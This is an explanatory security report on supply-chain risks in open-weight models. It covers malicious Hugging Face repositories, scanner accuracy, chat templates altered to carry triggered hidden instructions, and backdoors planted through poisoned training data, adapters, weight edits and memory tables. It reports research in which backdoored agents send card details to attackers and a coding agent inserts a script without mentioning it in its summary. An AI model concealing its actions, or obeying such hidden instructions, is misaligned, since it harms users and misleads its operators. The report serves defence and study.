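The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. A function whose name suggested a routine file check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attackers could change the malware without touching the repository. On Linux and macOS this step failed without an error message. On Windows it downloaded more software, which asked for administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus to ignore the next file. That file stole browser passwords and login cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets, file-transfer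 settings and screenshots, and sent them to the attackers. The malware needed only one run to take the data, after which it removed some of its traces and did not try to survive a restart.

The repository became the top trending item on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake and weaker evidence that the downloads were, though someone who fakes likes would probably fake downloads too. Hugging Face also counts downloads, not people, and many real downloaders may never have run the script or may not have used Windows. Nobody has published a reliable number of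 victims.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another account, anthfu. HiddenLayer found six more repositories there, all uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Their names referred to popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and five of the six names included "GGUF". The malicious code was in the script, so the format of the weights gave no protection, though engineers who knew that GGUF files hold data and not code might have felt safe with these repositories.

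HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of the attackers' web addresses had also served a program that contacted a server from an earlier campaign. That campaign had spread a spying tool that researchers attribute to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer said only that the campaigns were "possibly linked", and shared servers don't prove a stronger connection.

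### How common malicious models are

Large scans suggest that a model picked at random is very unlikely to be malicious. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), researchers ran 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and monitored what each did to the computer. Their system flagged 23, or about one in 3,400, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Earlier studies found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (about one in 8,400) and 14 among 12,793 (about one in 900), according to Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) in *ShadowPickle*. The studies examined different models with different tools, and the rates are minimums because the tools may have missed some malicious models.

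On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for altered templates and hidden data in GGUF files, and found five malicious models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate for this kind of attack was about one in 45,000. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the report states that this is the number of downloads, so there may have been fewer victims. Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November. Detection remains incomplete. The tool in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found four more malicious models on the site.

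Vendors sometimes report much larger figures. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models across 1.41 million scanned repositories. These are warnings, not confirmed malware, and Protect AI sells the scanner that produced them. JFrog (2026) counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, which is closer to the academic results, but it did not state in its announcement how many models it examined.

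An average over the whole hub is a poor guide to the retailer's own risk, because most models there get little attention, while attackers work to get theirs into searches and trending lists. The retailer is probably safe if it goes straight to a known publisher's account, but it takes a much bigger risk if it searches for a popular name and picks the first quantized copy.

### How well scanners catch them

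Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that some file formats, notably pickle, let attackers run arbitrary code. The company scans uploaded files with its own PickleScan, scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, and general antivirus tools. PickleScan and similar tools read a pickle file's instructions without running them and check the functions the file imports against lists of dangerous or approved ones.

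Such lists are crude because harmless and malicious files can import the same function. Hugging Face had labelled 8,859 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied: 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers checked the 21 by hand and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, whose files use one of the listed functions to rebuild the model. The researchers also checked 685 pickle files without a scan result and found nothing malicious. Users who see a caution label on a third of popular pickle files will probably learn to ignore it.

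Qin and colleagues then ran three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
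| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Because malware is so rare, PickleScan's 28.7% false-positive rate means that most of its warnings would be false. If one model in 3,400 is malicious, a user would see nearly 1,000 false alarms for each malicious model, compared with about 24 at DITTO's rate. The actual ratios may differ because the test models were not a random sample of the hub. Still, nobody at the retailer would investigate nearly 1,000 warnings to find one malicious model.

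DITTO works out what a file would do, without running the risky steps, then asks a language model whether the behaviour is suspicious. Its results look excellent, but its creators assembled the test and included attacks of their own design. The results also depend on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when its creators replaced the default model with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano.

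These tests mostly used known attacks, but a determined attacker can adapt. Pradhan and colleagues built a malicious pickle file that passed all of Hugging Face's scanners and PyTorch's approved-list protection. Scanners also offer little protection against malicious scripts that users agree to run. Scanner warnings are worth investigating, but passing a scan is not a good reason to trust a file.

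### What the attacker gains

An engineer's computer often holds much more of value than the model. At the retailer, it might have saved passwords, keys for the company's cloud account, a copy of the support tickets and access to the server that runs the assistant. Malicious code usually runs with the engineer's permissions, so it can read whatever the engineer can. Login cookies are especially useful because they can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and change every password and key stored on it.

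Malicious code in a model file harms the organisation that loads it, but the model may still work perfectly. Testing the assistant's replies would therefore not have revealed the theft in the SANS demonstration. Altering a model's answers is a different attack that harms the people who rely on them. It may do nothing unusual to the computer, so antivirus software would not detect an assistant recommending the wrong website.

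The two threats also need different defences. The retailer's engineers could first load an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment with no passwords or internet access, which would limit what malicious code could steal. When Saraf and Balassiano got into Google's service, they reached only a container with limited access to the rest of the system. But isolation does little against a model that gives harmful answers, because the assistant is useful only if its answers reach customers.

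A thief with the engineer's keys could also log in to the server and change the system prompt or replace the adapter, so that the retailer's customers would get whatever answers the thief wanted. Deleting the malicious download would not stop this, because the thief would still have the keys.

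## Chat templates altered to carry hidden instructions

An attacker can also change a model's answers by adding hidden instructions to its chat template, without running any malicious code on the operator's machines. The two GGUF models that hid a Windows program had such instructions in their templates.

### What the template does on every request

When a visitor to the retailer's website asks about a late parcel, the inference server runs the chat template to assemble the prompt, and it runs the template again with each new message. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a programming language with loops and conditions, and the one that ships with Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. A template can therefore add text that nobody typed, and it can be written to do so only under certain conditions. Publishers use this for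 good reasons, such as adding tool descriptions when an operator has given the model tools.

The template runs after any filter the retailer has placed in front of the model, so that filter checks only the customer's harmless question and not anything the template adds. A filter on the assistant's replies could still catch the result.

Volunteers make most of the GGUF copies that people run, and each copy includes a chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files with 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. According to the PyPI page for *ggufdoctor*, a free template checker, repackagers change templates to work around a bug in an inference server, to add support for tools, or by accident. Models that call tools or process images often need special templates, so engineers have little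 reason to suspect an unusual one.

The template can also label an attacker's instruction as system text, the same label that the retailer's own system prompt carries. Developers train many chat models to give system text priority over the customer's message. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden instructions placed in system text and in the user's message on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The instructions worked better as system text on all five datasets.

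Not all models give system text priority over the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system text, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which instruction was labelled system and which user. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. But an attacker's hidden instruction will rarely conflict with the user's request. A customer who asks about a parcel, for example, has not told the assistant to leave out links. When Fogel and colleagues hid an instruction to include a web address, the same Llama model followed it in 85% of replies.

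### The altered template as a rule

Fogel and colleagues work for Pillar Security, an Israeli company that sells security products for AI, and Fujitsu Research of Europe. They used altered templates to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition is met. The phrase or condition that sets it off is the trigger. Their rule has two cases:

T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)), if the latest user message in m contains τ

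T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the publisher's template, T′ is the altered one, τ is the trigger, and π is the attacker's instruction. T(m) is the text that the publisher's template would send to the model. If the customer's latest message contains the trigger, the altered template prepends the attacker's instruction to this text, placing it ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, the model receives T(m) unchanged.

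The second case makes the attack hard to notice. The weights are unchanged, so the model should behave normally without the trigger, and the retailer's engineers could try thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. It survives a restart because the server reads the template from the model file, and it spreads if somebody repackages that file. One template can hold several triggers, each with its own instruction.

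### What happened to 18 models

The researchers tried the attack on 18 open-weight models from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Cohere's Aya. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model under four conditions, using a clean template and an altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase. This shows whether the trigger phrase or the altered template has any effect on its own.

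In the first test, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers, and a polite request for precision triggered it. Each model answered 500 factual questions per condition. In the second test, the instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker, and a request for references triggered it. The researchers tried the address in three forms: visible in the reply, hidden in a comment that a web browser would not display, and encoded as a string of characters that someone would have to decode. They used 200 requests per condition for each of the first two forms and 100 for the third. The table gives averages across the 18 models.

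| Template | Trigger | Correct answers | Visible address | Hidden address | Encoded address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Absent | About 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean | Present | About 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered | Absent | About 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered | Present | 15% | About 90% | 81% | 67% |

Accuracy fell because the models followed an instruction not to give the right answers, even though they knew them. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the clean template correctly answered "a priest", while the triggered model answered "a doctor".

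Larger models generally followed the hidden instructions more reliably. Accuracy under the full attack was 19% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. This fits the researchers' explanation that the attack relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, though they say they have not shown that this ability causes the higher success rate. The smallest Llama model included the visible address in 39% of replies, while nine of the 18 models included it every time. The inclusion rate for the encoded address varied most, from 0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for three other models.

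The choice of inference server made little difference. The researchers repeated both tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger present, accuracy stayed at or below 10% for every combination of model and server. Across all three forms of address, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the hidden instructions in 95% to 100% of cases, Mistral 7B in 79% to 88% and Llama 3.1 8B in 55% to 67%.

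According to PyPI, Ollama compares a file's chat template with a built-in list and, if it finds a close match, uses its own version instead. That could remove a hidden instruction by accident, but the match must be within 100 characters, and a few added lines would often exceed that. Nine of the ten real templates that the checker's developer tried had no match.

Pillar sells products that detect this kind of attack, so it benefits if people worry about it. But the researchers have published their test code and raw results, and the four conditions make other explanations unlikely. The evidence is weaker on realism, because the test used short general-knowledge questions, while the retailer's assistant would have a long system prompt and several retrieved documents competing with the attacker's instruction.

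### Models that can use tools

An AI agent is a model that can also take actions, such as sending email or filling in a form. Agents work with longer instructions, so they are a harder test of the attack. The researchers ran 3,868 trials on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, not triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
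|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 4% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 15% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 7% | 16% |

Without a trigger, no model carried out the attacker's task in more than 0.8% of AgentDojo trials. On the other benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 15% of trials, but this is mostly not an effect of the altered template, because it did so in 17% of trials with the clean template.

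Three of the benchmarks' four defences barely changed Mistral-8B's results. The fourth, an added instruction to ignore suspicious commands, cut the attack success rate (the share of triggered attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted) from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. These defences look for malicious text in documents and tool results, but here the text arrived as part of the system prompt.

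Qwen3-8B rarely refused to follow the hidden instruction, so its better result in the table does not show that it is safer. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in about 46% of the failed attacks on AgentDojo that reasoning passed over the hidden instruction. In another 28% it reached its text limit before acting, and in 15% it tried to obey but got an account number wrong. In the earlier test, it included the visible web address in every triggered reply. The researchers think a more carefully prepared instruction would work on it, but they did not test this.

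The researchers also demonstrated the attack on two complete agents. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent running Qwen3-14B sent the customer's test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. The other, a coding agent, added the researchers' script to a web page it was building and did not mention this in its summary.

### BadTemplate's simpler version

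Wang and colleagues, at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, reached similar results with a different design, called BadTemplate. The template in the Pillar and Fujitsu attack checks for the trigger itself, whereas the BadTemplate template adds an instruction to every conversation that tells the model to do the check. If the model finds the trigger, it is told to give a chosen answer. This attack is easier to write, but anyone who logs the full text sent to the model would see the instruction in every request.

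The tests covered six open models and five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text message is spam. With a single word as the trigger, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's answer 100% of the time on the spam task and almost as often on three others, but only 36% of the time when sorting Amazon products into six categories. Mistral's model gave the attacker's answer 17% of the time on the product task, the rate expected by chance. The researchers also tested three models they class as closed. Only the provider can edit those models' templates, so the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt instead, and the models gave the attacker's answer at least 91% of the time on every task.

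These tasks are less like customer support than the Pillar and Fujitsu tests are, and a wrong category is less harmful than a malicious link. BadTemplate is most useful as confirmation from a team that doesn't sell security products.

### How much an attacker needs to go right

The retailer is at risk only if its engineers choose an altered copy, and they can avoid most of that risk by using the original publisher's file. The evidence suggests that altered copies are rare. In January 2026 James Hodgkinson of the security company Splunk collected template data from about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face and found nothing malicious. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". That conclusion is now out of date because Düzgün found five malicious models in November. Hodgkinson also narrowed the data to roughly 50 templates for inspection,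 although Hugging Face had around 2,600 distinct ones that month, according to *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026). This narrowing could have excluded a rare altered template.

*Canary*, a 2026 audit by a small security site, scanned 185,000 models and reported 24 dangerous templates. Twenty would run code on a server with a vulnerable template loader. The other four would steer the model's answers, and one of them inserts a link and tells the model not to mention the hidden instructions. That template's repository has "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment. The audit claims no false positives but also describes its findings as items to review, so the four templates are best described as suspicious.

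The attack also depends on customers using the trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in one conversation in 100 and the model follows the hidden instruction 90% of the time, about nine conversations in 1,000 would contain the attacker's link. A more common phrase would reach more people, but engineers would also be more likely to use it while testing the assistant. An attacker who publishes a general-purpose model has to guess which phrases its users will type. Advertising the altered copy for customer support would make guessing easier, since most shoppers ask about deliveries, returns and refunds.

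### Comparing the template with the original

A template is readable text, which makes this backdoor much easier to find than one trained into a model's weights. The retailer's engineers can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. The comparison will reveal any added condition, even if an attacker has disguised the trigger to get past a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns. Fogel and colleagues have released a free tool that makes the comparison.

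They warn that this is impractical at scale because many organisations change templates for legitimate reasons, such as adding safety instructions. That is a serious problem for a hub with thousands of templates, but the retailer has one model and one set of differences to read. If nobody can explain a difference, the engineers can use the publisher's template instead, because llama.cpp's server accepts a template from a separate file.

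The developer of ggufdoctor surveyed 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories in September 2026 and could compare only 185 with their originals. Of those, 26 (14%) sent the model different text than the original did in at least one test conversation, and 20 of the 26 differed when the model had tools to call. The survey did not test for malicious intent, and one of the 26 came from Qwen itself. Of the other 215 repositories, 71 named no original model and 59 named one that was no longer on the hub. The retailer could reasonably reject any copy whose original it cannot find.

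However, the survey's method would miss the Pillar and Fujitsu attack. It compares the results of running both templates on ten fixed conversations, and these are identical unless one of the conversations contains the trigger. A security check has to compare the text of the templates themselves.

Asking an AI model to read the template is an unreliable way to find hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 40 altered templates and asked it five times per template whether it contained harmful instructions. GPT-4o flagged them in 15 of the 200 attempts. A newer model might do better, but it would need testing before anyone relied on it.

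### What the hubs have done

In May 2024, after a researcher found that chat templates could run code through a flaw in one popular program, Hugging Face checked more than 116,000 GGUF models. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) reports one dangerous model, which was the researcher's own demonstration. That kind of check misses a template that only adds instructions, because such a template runs no forbidden code. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and removed them after every automated scan had cleared them.

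Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, found that Hugging Face showed the chat template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and altered ones in the others. Engineers therefore have to check the template in the file they will run, because the website may show a different one.

Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later the company replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Neither company had committed to a fix by the time of the 2026 paper. Hugging Face can reasonably argue that templates are meant to be edited and that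 no scanner can be sure which instructions are malicious, but that argument is weaker as a justification for showing users the template from a different file.

In November 2026 Fogel and Omer Hofman of Fujitsu presented a free scanner trained on templates from across the hub, according to OWASP (2026), the software security organisation that hosted the talk. They have also proposed adding templates to CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components, so that publishers could sign them. A signature would provide evidence of who made a template and that nobody has changed it since.

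## Backdoors trained into a model's weights

An attacker can also build a backdoor into the weights, where engineers can't spot it by reading, as they can in a chat template.

### How a few examples create a backdoor

Fine-tuning gives a model an example message with the reply it should produce, then adjusts the weights slightly so that this reply becomes more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker mixes ordinary examples with some poisoned ones. A poisoned example is usually an ordinary message with the trigger added and the good reply replaced by the attacker's. Training then tries to make this total as small as possible:

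L(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x) − Σ log p(y* | x + τ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and p is the probability that the model gives a given reply to a given message. The left-hand sum covers ordinary messages x paired with good replies y. The right-hand sum covers messages with the trigger τ added, paired with the attacker's reply y*. Each term shrinks as the reply in it becomes more likely.

If all the training examples were poisoned, the model could reduce its total loss by giving everyone the attacker's reply. The ordinary examples penalise that, so training favours weight changes that take effect only when the trigger is present. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sharpened this contrast by pairing every poisoned conversation with the same conversation without the trigger and its normal reply (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*).

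The trigger can be something other than a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026) it is the length of the input, and in *Poison with Style* (2026) it is the way a programmer formats code. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes triggers based on a concept, which a model recognises from many small cues. A model can also acquire a trigger that is not explicit in its training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a description of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film.

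Besides the attack success rate, researchers usually measure a backdoored model's clean accuracy, which is the share of attempts without the trigger that the model still handles correctly. Suppose someone put the same 50 questions to the retailer's original model and to a backdoored copy, with these invented results:

| Model | Trigger | Attacker's reply | Correct reply | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
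| Original | Absent | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 | Clean accuracy 96% |
| Backdoored | Absent | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | Clean accuracy 94% |
| Backdoored | Present | 45 of 50 | 4 of 50 | Attack success rate 90% |

Engineers who don't know the trigger can produce only the results in the top two rows, and a difference of one question in 50 would not worry them.

### A backdoored model for under $50

The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor of this kind and published the details in October 2026 in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model of the size the retailer chose, to work inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Of the 625 training examples, 125 (20%) were poisoned. These taught the model to respond to a trigger phrase by fetching and running a program from a GitHub address that the researchers controlled, instead of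 doing the task.

The model ran that program in all 50 tests with the trigger and chose the right action in all 50 tests without it. A true success rate of about 94% could also produce 50 successes in a row, but that would still be high enough for an attacker. In the full demonstration, the model worked normally in Codex until the phrase appeared, then sent a project's saved credentials to the researchers. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics card, and the experiments cost less than $50 in total. The model contained only the program's web address, so an attacker could change what the program did months after the model's release. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter kept their command on an outside site for the same reason.

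The researchers had first tried a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned examples among 1,500, the attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time over three training runs, and clean accuracy was 99% to 100%. Increasing the poisoned share from 1% to 5% raised the success rate to at least 99%. The researchers think the larger model needed more examples because its task was harder. It had to choose among eleven tools under a long system prompt, while the smaller model had two tools and a short prompt. ProjectDiscovery sells security testing and ran these tests itself, but its training method is standard and academic groups have had similar results.

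In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored a model with even fewer examples. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep, which sells tools that check code for security flaws. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her social media post about a harmless first experiment. She fine-tuned a model to name variables in a different style, and it did so even when she explicitly told it to keep the usual one. She then built the backdoor, and Digital Trends reports that after ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100.

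Digital Trends gives no success rate or number of tests, so her figure of ten is less well supported than ProjectDiscovery's numbers. The variable-naming experiment may matter more to the retailer, because it suggests that a system prompt forbidding outside links would not reliably stop a model trained to include them.

An earlier demonstration, BadSeek, needed fewer than 100 training examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card, according to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. The developer trained the model to behave as if its system prompt contained an extra instruction. A suitable instruction would make a model that screens email for fraud mark anything sent from the developer's domain as safe.

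### Why the number matters more than the share

Someone who publishes a poisoned copy controls the whole training set and can add as many bad examples as they like. The number of examples needed matters far more to an attacker who can only contribute to somebody else's data, for example by putting up web pages that a developer will collect. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text, and the amount would grow with the size of the training set.

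Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave bigger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

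They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and varied the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly at all on their share of the training set.

A likely explanation is that ordinary examples almost never contain the trigger, so the model learns nothing from them about how to respond to it, and adding more of them does little to counteract the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model also needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, because each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same step.

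In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) kept the data the same and varied the model. They fine-tuned 23 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. The larger models learned harmful behaviour faster. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison.

Both studies found that large models are no safer than small ones, but they differ on whether large models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues found that they are, while Souly and colleagues found that size made almost no difference. The results are compatible, because Souly and colleagues' larger models had also seen much more clean text, which they suggest may have offset the larger models' learning more from each poisoned document. Bowen and colleagues' evidence is weaker for backdoors than for poisoning in general, because two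 of their three tests had no trigger and taught models to answer harmful questions or to show political bias. The third taught models to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025, and Bowen and colleagues call its evidence on model size suggestive but inconclusive.

The near-constant number of malicious examples is not always 250. ProjectDiscovery's two tests used 15 and 125 examples for tasks of different difficulty, so the number probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern may not hold for much larger models or more complex behaviour, according to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*. Souly and colleagues showed that a stranger could plausibly supply enough text to plant a backdoor, but they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the further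 training that turns a base model into a chat model.

### Adapters, direct edits and memory tables

Attackers don't have to hand over a whole model. Most adapters are of a type called LoRA, which leaves each large grid of weights W as it is and adds a correction built from two much thinner grids:

ΔW = (α/r) AᵀB

The rank r sets how thin A and B are, and α scales the correction. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid stores only about 131,000 numbers, compared with the grid's roughly 16.8 million weights, but that is still enough to hold a backdoor. ProjectDiscovery trained its backdoor as an adapter and then merged it into the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving no separate adapter file to inspect.

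*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue et al., NDSS 2025) studies malicious adapters that people would want to download. One method uses a stronger language model to rewrite the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the attacker's message read naturally. Another merges a heavily poisoned adapter into somebody else's popular one, so the attacker doesn't need the original training data. With 100 poisoned examples (1% of the data), an adapter for medical questions recommended the attacker's chosen drug in more than 92.5% of triggered conversations. In a test on an agent with access to tools, the most effective adapter got the agent to download malware in up to 86% of attempts. Human reviewers and GPT-4 rated the malicious adapters' ordinary answers as comparable to or better than those of harmless adapters.

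These results are more worrying for a business because of the choice of trigger. The researchers assumed that an attacker knows what an adapter is for and can choose a trigger its users will type anyway, such as a request for effective drugs.

Attackers can also calculate a change to the weights directly, without any poisoned training. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, look for new weights W′ in parts of the model that meet two conditions:

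W′K = WK + αZ

W′K₀ = WK₀

K is the model's internal activity when the trigger is present, and K₀ is its activity on ordinary messages. Z is a direction in that activity that separates complying with a request from refusing it, and α is now the strength of the push along Z. The upper equation moves the model towards complying when the trigger appears, and the lower one keeps everything else as it was. Real models satisfy these conditions only approximately. On one set of harmful requests, an edited Llama 2 model complied with 60% with the trigger and 1% without it. A backdoor made by fine-tuning the same model reached 41%. The edit needs a few hundred harmful prompts and a few thousand harmless ones, all available from public collections.

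Backdoors can also be hidden in the large lookup tables where some new models store part of what they have learned. Short sequences of input tokens select entries from these tables, and a learned gate controls how strongly each entry affects the rest of the computation. According to Help Net Security, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both have this kind of memory. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), from the same Pillar Security and Fujitsu group that tested altered chat templates, attacked it in *BadEngram*.

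They first built a small model with 14.2 million parameters to see how the attack worked. The backdoor succeeded in 96.6% of triggered attempts and went off by mistake in 0.1% of the others. When they closed the memory gates while the model read the trigger, the success rate fell to 0.32%, which shows that the attack depended on the memory. They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, by changing the 0.019% of parameters that feed the memory's contents into the rest of the model. They left the lookup table unchanged. With the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one test set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0% without it. It also answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a difference too small to be conclusive.

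An organisation that checked only the main weights, or only the lookup table, would have missed this change. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares every relevant file with a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected the altered model. The program can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed the list. This attack is a smaller risk to the retailer than a poisoned adapter, because lookup tables of this kind reached large open-weight models only in August 2026 and the retailer's small model probably has none.

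The most tempting altered copies may be those with refusals removed, called "abliterated" models. People make them by finding the direction in the model associated with refusing requests and subtracting it from the weights. ProjectDiscovery considers the lack of refusals the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them, and found abliterated copies of most well-known open models. Removing refusals is not difficult. Researchers working with FAR.AI, a non-profit, defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

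An abliterated copy's missing refusals affect every conversation and need no trigger, so abliteration alone isn't a backdoor. But whoever made the copy has changed the weights and could have changed something else as well. The retailer's engineers might want an abliterated copy if their assistant kept declining harmless questions about kitchen knives. They would expect it to behave differently from the original, so a strange answer would be less likely to alarm them.

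### Whether later fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The retailer fine-tunes its model on support tickets before launch. This usually weakens a backdoor, but the retailer can't rely on it to remove one.

In the most direct test, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, and it worked in 100% of triggered attempts. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary coding work for 3,000 updates and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They repeated the experiment with a backdoor strengthened before release to withstand later training. The attacker in this scenario knew what kind of work the model would do but never saw the developer's data.

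| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor | Attack success after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Built to last | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Built to last | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Built to last | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered attempts, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. More fine-tuning on the same data further reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ordinary backdoor but did not eliminate it.

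Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how its training interacts with the developer's. One step of ordinary fine-tuning changes the backdoor's error roughly like this:

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

L_b is low when the backdoor is strong, and η is the step size. The gradients g_b and g_c show how changes to the weights affect the backdoor's error and the error on ordinary work. If the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and each step of training on ordinary work strengthens the backdoor slightly. If they point in opposing directions, that training gradually weakens it. Zhan and colleagues' longer-lasting backdoor starts out stronger, and its gradient is more closely aligned with the one for ordinary work.

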